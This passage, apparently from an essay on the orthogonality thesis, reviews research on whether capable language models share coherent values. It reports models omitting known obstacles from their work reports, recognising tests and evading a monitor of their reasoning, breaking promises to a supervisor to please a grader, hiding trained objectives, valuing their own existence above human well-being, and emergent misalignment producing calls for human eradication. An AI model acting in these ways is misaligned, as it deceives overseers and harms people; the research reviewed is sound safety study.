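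The survey was informal, and the participants came mostly from Sohl-Dickstein's professional circle. Close agreement among them would show that researchers with similar training use the word "intelligent" in similar ways, not that they had detected an order independent of human interests.

The design also could not reveal a partial order. Judges who have to sort a list must put a crow above or below a chess program, even if they think the comparison makes no sense. Averaging their lists then gives a total order whatever the judges believed. A better survey would let judges answer "neither" and check whether different judges gave that answer for the same pairs.

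Sohl-Dickstein found that the things people judged more intelligent were the ones other people judged less coherent. This held among organisms, AI models and institutions. An ant seems to pursue a few fixed goals, while a clever person or a large company pursues many that conflict. The result appears to contradict Jessica Taylor's argument that preferences become more coherent as intelligence rises, though judges may find it easier to see a single purpose in a simple thing.

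He and others later tested the idea directly on language models. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2026) separates errors that a model makes consistently from errors that vary when it tries the same task again. It counts a model as less coherent when a larger share of its errors vary. Failures became less coherent as models spent longer reasoning. The effect of model size depended on the task, and in several cases larger models were less coherent than smaller ones.

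### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

Researchers have also measured what models prefer by asking them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes for *Utility Engineering*, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which outcome each model preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question several times, with the descriptions in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

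There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so the researchers asked about a selection and fitted a utility function to the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome *x* varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability that a language model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ turns its input into a probability using the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. If one set of averages and variances predicts choices that were not used to fit it, the preferences are fairly coherent.

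Larger models had more coherent preferences by several measures. They chose more decisively and stuck to their choices more often when the question changed slightly. They also had fewer circular preferences. Choosing by coin toss would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in less than 1%. A single utility function also fitted the answers of larger models better.

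This supports Taylor's claim about the form of preferences, at least for models' stated preferences. It doesn't conflict with the results of *The Hot Mess of AI*, which measured whether models repeat the same mistakes on tasks. A model can have consistent preferences and still make different mistakes each time it attempts a task.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that the preference rankings of different models became more alike as the models became more capable. A strong version of the orthogonality thesis, on which capability and goals are unrelated, does not predict this. The researchers suggested that overlapping training data might be responsible. Not all of the shared values were reassuring, since some models valued their own existence above human well-being.

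Critics doubt that the answers reveal stable values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested methods for measuring the cultural values of language models. They found that answers changed considerably with the format of the question, and that a model's position on some values poorly predicted its position on others. If changing the format can reverse an answer, a preference measured in one format may partly reflect that format.

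Mazeika and colleagues tried to deal with one such effect by swapping the order of the options. If a model always answers "A", it chooses each outcome half the time across the two orders, so the method records it as indifferent. This is a sensible way to cancel the bias, but it makes a model that ignores the question look the same as one that has no preference. Small models may ignore the question more often because they understand it less well. Some of the increase in decisiveness with size could therefore come from better reading comprehension rather than from a developing system of values.

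Forcing a choice creates another difficulty, which also affects Sohl-Dickstein's survey, because a model that considers two outcomes incomparable still has to pick one. The low rate of circular preferences is harder to dismiss, since random or careless answers would produce many more. It is good evidence that larger models answer this kind of question consistently. The questionnaire didn't test whether they would act on the same preferences while working on a task.

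### Safety scores and general capability

If better values came automatically with capability, more capable models should score better on safety tests. To check this, Ren, Basart and colleagues, in *Safetywashing* (2024), used the first principal component of models' scores on ordinary benchmarks as a measure of general capability, and correlated it with scores on tests that other researchers had designed to measure safety.

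Some correlations were high, at roughly 0.8 for ETHICS, which asks models to judge whether everyday actions are wrong, and for TruthfulQA, which checks whether they repeat common misconceptions. The paper treated this as a fault in the tests, because a developer could make a model more knowledgeable, see its "safety" score rise and claim progress on safety without having worked on it. The correlation was strongly negative for a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, because more capable models generally know more, including about dangerous subjects. Results were less favourable on tests of conduct than on tests of moral knowledge. One test of conduct, MACHIAVELLI, puts a model in text-based adventure games where unethical choices are often rewarded.

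These results come from old models, but newer ones still show higher capability without a matching gain in conduct. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's assessment that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The newer model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Its general capability rose by five points on both the Epoch and Artificial Analysis indexes. One pair of models can't establish a trend, but here a large gain in capability brought no general improvement in behaviour.

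Models of similar capability can also get very different alignment scores. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are level on Epoch's index, yet Mowshowitz reports that Astra scored 37.6% and Fable 9.3% on the alignment part of a benchmark called GDPx. Much of Astra's lead came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where it asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data.

Mowshowitz doesn't think Astra is the better-behaved model. He calls it "pretty misaligned" because it tends to pursue whatever an automatic grader will reward and to drift from what the user asked for. The two judgements are compatible if respecting privacy and sticking to instructions are separate habits. Alignment would then have the same problem as capability, since someone has to decide how much each habit matters. Alignment also has a further problem, because people may disagree about whether a model should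 follow an instruction it has good reason to think harmful.

### What a correlation can show

Suppose one company makes three large models and trains all of them to refuse dangerous requests, while another makes three small models and trains none of them to refuse. Size and refusal will be perfectly correlated across the six models, even if size has no effect on refusal. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need models of different sizes that were otherwise trained the same way.

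Few comparisons between commercial models come close to this. Developers train on much of the same public text, learn from one another's published methods and sometimes train new models on the output of older ones. They also tend to put the most effort into shaping the behaviour of their most capable models. The 23 models in *Utility Engineering* are therefore not 23 independent tests of how intelligence affects values. If the most capable models have similar values, their shared training may explain the similarity better than their intelligence does.

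If future developers use similar data and methods, their models may still have similar values, whatever the cause. A forecaster could reasonably rely on the correlation until someone changes the training, but could not assume that a machine from a very different process, such as one that learned mostly by competing in simulated environments, would have those values too.

Even a perfect correlation between capability and values in existing models would be evidence only about which minds our present methods tend to produce. It could not refute the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which minds are possible. Experiments that deliberately give a model unusual goals test that claim more directly.

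Most of the measurements are affected by the difference between knowing human values and holding them. A model can score high on ETHICS just by predicting what people will call wrong. The forced choices in *Utility Engineering* come somewhat closer to measuring a model's preferences, but a model could also answer them by working out what a helpful assistant would say. The better it understood that role, the more coherent its answers would be, and the more they would resemble those of other models playing the same role.

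Tests of conduct avoid part of this problem, but they work only if the model behaves as it would elsewhere. According to the assessment that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. This makes good values harder to establish than capability. A model can hide an ability by failing on purpose, but if it proves a hard theorem it hasn't seen before, without cheating, that is strong evidence of capability. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good values, because a model with bad values could behave the same way, and a more capable model would find this easier.

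## What training experiments show about giving models arbitrary goals

Experiments can separate the effects of capability from the effects of training, which surveys of existing models can't do. Researchers train copies of one model towards different aims and check whether the copies remain equally capable. They usually fine-tune the copies, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples.

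### Hidden objectives

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a version of Anthropic's Claude an unusual goal, which was to get high scores from reward models. These models predict how highly people would rate an answer, and developers often use them to train language models. Marks and colleagues wrote documents about fictitious flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and trained Claude on these documents. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. Claude also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned to seek high scores from reward models in general and not just to exploit the flaws it had practiced on.

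It is unclear whether this reduced Claude's general capabilities. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reviews what eleven earlier projects of this kind measured. According to the review, Marks and colleagues reported how often the trained behaviour appeared, but did not report on the model's general knowledge or the quality of its ordinary conversation.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional AI called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, which gave 56 models. Every one showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. They checked only three of the models for lost ability, and these kept an average of 95.4% of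 the original's performance across four tests of following instructions. These models also sometimes invented facts about PRISM-4 or went off topic.

A loss of about 5% could mean that the new goal itself makes the model less capable, which would contradict strong orthogonality, or that fine-tuning does some damage whatever it teaches. Wang and colleagues have evidence for the second explanation. They took 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car. These models scored 85.7% as high as the original model on conversation. Wang and colleagues then taught the same rules to fresh copies by a different method, training them to prefer the right answer in a pair, and the new versions did significantly better. At least some of the damage therefore came from the first training method rather than the rules.

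They also trained a medical model to choose more aggressive treatment for young patients, then scaled down the change training had made to it. At four fifths of its full size, the change produced the bias about as often as before. Shrinking it further eventually weakened the bias, but as the change shrank over the whole range, the model's medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's.

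Most of these behaviours are far from being final goals. A model that flatters people may do so out of habit, without any purpose, and the researchers told each PRISM-4 model which character it was before testing it. The Claude experiment comes closer to showing a final goal, because Claude used methods it had not practised.

### Two aims that look alike

Language models now learn many skills by attempting tasks that an automatic grader marks. A model whose goal is high marks will behave exactly like one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. As with the commuter's umbrella, more than one goal could explain the same behaviour.

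Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate a model's goals from its capabilities by changing what it believes. They fine-tune two copies of the model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then face a coding task that they can complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The copies start with the same skills, so a large difference in their behavior shows whose approval the model seeks.

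They applied this to OpenAI's o3 at different stages of a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. Late in the run, the copy that believed the grader wanted the task finished broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. Earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. Training for capability had apparently also made the model care more about the grader. That supports Jessica Taylor's view that goals tend to change as capability rises, at least under this kind of training, though it doesn't rule out other training that could have produced the same skills without the change.

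The method assumes that the documents change only the model's beliefs. This is only roughly true. In the early copies, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty had made the model more honest.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one bad thing can change its behaviour in unrelated areas, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. In conversations unrelated to code, its answers then included suggestions of violence as a way to make quick cash and calls for human eradication. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found such answers 20% of the time on eight questions they selected and 6% of the time on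 48 they had registered in advance.

Their most informative comparison used nearly the same insecure code, but the request explained that it was for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to be what spread to other subjects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds that training on secure code didn't produce the misalignment either, and that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

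Such changes matter for the orthogonality thesis only if the model hasn't simply become worse at everything. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured both misbehaviour and capability. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, including insecure code and bad financial advice, and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour outside the subject of the training. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers.

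The score is the increase in a model's rate of misbehaviour after training, divided by the largest increase possible. A model that misbehaves in 20% of its answers before training and 60% after has risen 40 percentage points out of a possible 80, so it scores 0.5. The capability column shows the average result on tests of science, school mathematics and following instructions.

| Model | Shift towards misbehaviour | Change in capability, percentage points |
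|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

The controls hardly changed. Ministral's large shift may partly reflect lost ability, but four of the models in the middle of the table behaved noticeably worse while their test scores changed by less than two points. The test scores are an incomplete measure of lost ability, however. Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 points, and Domingues and colleagues counted misbehaviour only among coherent answers. Qwen3.8-27B may have shown no effect because of its unusual design, in which the fine-tuning method left an important part of most layers untouched.

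Other researchers doubt that the effect is as robust as the first reports suggested. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small Llama model on unpopular tastes in art and similar matters, and 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

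Nadaf could not reproduce the security-course comparison in the answers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version. He did find a small difference in the expected direction in the first step of training. Rates of a few per cent therefore show little by themselves. The larger shifts that Domingues and colleagues measured against matched controls are much better evidence.

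### Aims that change together

If copies of one model can score nearly the same on tests but behave very differently, then skill doesn't determine conduct, at least at that level of capability. This gives the orthogonality thesis limited support. But nobody trained these models to have the goal of getting rid of humans. They acquired it while learning to write insecure code, so the experiments are evidence against the idea that developers can set a model's goals one at a time.

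In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. They could also use a model's internal activity before the training to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The side effects seem to depend on connections already in the model.

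These connections can sometimes be broken. Sheshadri and colleagues taught Llama fairly specific behaviours. In one of their two methods, they made half the training conversations ordinary ones to keep the rest of the model's behaviour normal. But according to Domingues and colleagues, existing remedies for emergent misalignment reduce it without removing it, and some only hide it until a particular kind of prompt brings it out.

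The links in these experiments are between one aim and another, rather than between aims and intelligence. If some aims come together, developers have less choice than the orthogonality thesis might lead them to expect, but a combination that includes contempt for humans may still be possible at any level of capability.

### Directions inside the model

As a language model reads, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. Researchers can treat this list as a point in space, and a consistent pattern of change in the numbers as a direction. They can push the model along a direction by adding that pattern to the list while the model runs, and then see how its answers change.

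OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a tool that breaks these lists into simpler patterns. The pattern that most effectively pushed GPT-4o towards misalignment, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in GPT-4o's original training text. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions for evil, flattery and making things up by comparing a model's activity when told to show a trait with its activity when told not to. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction for the helpful character that models adopt by default. Some ordinary conversations make a model drift away from that character.

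Nadaf tested whether such a structure causes emergent misalignment. He gave the Qwen model the same passages twice, once after saying the speaker was dangerously reckless and once after saying the speaker was careful. Before any bad training, the differences between the two cases pointed the same way across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the reckless-versus-careful directions to the untouched model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so he could not separate the misalignment from that behaviour.

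*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four other models. Of 126 patterns that looked relevant, about a fifth could make a well-behaved model misaligned. The strongest raised the misalignment rate in Google's Gemma 3 27B to 62%, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. Strengthening a pattern for polite expressions of uncertainty had the opposite effect, cutting one misaligned model's rate from 27.5% to 1.25%.

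### Does the model contain an ordering of goals?

A direction in the model that runs from good conduct to bad looks like the natural ordering of goals that distances between reward functions could not provide. It affects what the model does, and nobody put it there on purpose.

The direction by itself doesn't determine which end is better, though. Multiplying it by minus one describes the same line equally well, with the villain at the top. Researchers label one end "toxic" because they disapprove of what the model does there, and Nadaf located his directions using descriptions of people as reckless or careful.

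A single scale doesn't capture all the ways of behaving badly either. Domingues and colleagues found that among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of eight kinds of misbehaviour. One model might deceive more and another discriminate more, so, like Anna and Clara, they can't be ranked.

Models most likely learn the direction from human judgements in their training text. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful patterns, and found many stories about villains and domination. Gupta and colleagues' experiment with unpopular tastes also supports this explanation. Liking an ugly painting isn't wicked, so if training a model to like one makes it slightly more wicked, the direction may track what people look down on as much as what is bad. That small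 effect could also come from general damage caused by odd training data.

None of this proves where the direction came from. The web documents stood in for the models' real training text, which is secret, and fine-tuning models on the human-written documents didn't reliably make them misaligned. Fine-tuning them on question-and-answer pairs that another AI wrote from the same material produced misaligned answers up to 10.8% of the time. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role, and that the AI-written pairs point to this character more efficiently.

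They also say that the direct test, which they could not afford, would be to add such documents to a model's original training, or remove them, and see what changes. Using an invented vice would make the result clearer. Suppose researchers trained two models from scratch on the same text, except that the villains build heaps of 91 pebbles in one version and the heroes build them in the other. They would then fine-tune both models on insecure code and ask them about pebbles. If the direction reflects what people condemn, the first model should start to recommend heaps of 91 and the second should start to advise against them. If it reflects something about goals that doesn't depend on human opinion, changing who builds the heaps should make no difference.

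A bolder version of the experiment would reverse the morals of all the training text, so that it praised cruelty and condemned kindness. If cruelty still went together with deceit inside the model, human approval could not be what links them. The link would still have an ordinary explanation, since people who want to hurt others often need to deceive them. The result would show that some goals naturally belong together, but a moral realist would need a further argument to rank one group of goals above another.

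### Whether the models have stable aims

These experiments all describe a model as having an aim, but a system whose behaviour serves a different purpose each time it runs hardly has a final goal. Hägele and colleagues investigated this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by dividing a model's error into bias and variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but its average answer is correct, so the error is all variance.

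They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The models made less consistent errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same science question were less consistent than shorter ones, though about as accurate.

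As models in the Qwen3 family grew, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed about as inconsistent or became more so, though that trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

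Averaging many attempts reduces variance, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the measurements. Variance can make up a larger share of the error while total error falls, so behaviour need not become more erratic overall. The tests also measure consistency against the right answer to a task, not against any goal the model might have. A chess player who loses in a different way every time may still want very much to win. Hägele and colleagues warn that bias could come to dominate if developers train a model towards a badly specified objective, such as the one the graders in the o3 experiment arguably set.

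When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time, so it is hard to say that it has a settled desire to survive. A model without settled goals is neither an example of the orthogonality thesis nor a counterexample to it, because the thesis is about agents that have final goals.

All the models in these experiments also learned to think from human text. That text contains many flatterers, cheats and villains for them to imitate, but few characters who care only about the number of paperclips. If fine-tuning mostly selects among characters that a model already knows, it can reach only a small and very human part of the space of goals. A failed attempt to train a language model into a paperclip maximiser might show only that its training text contained no such character. It would be weak evidence about a machine that had learned to plan without human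 text.
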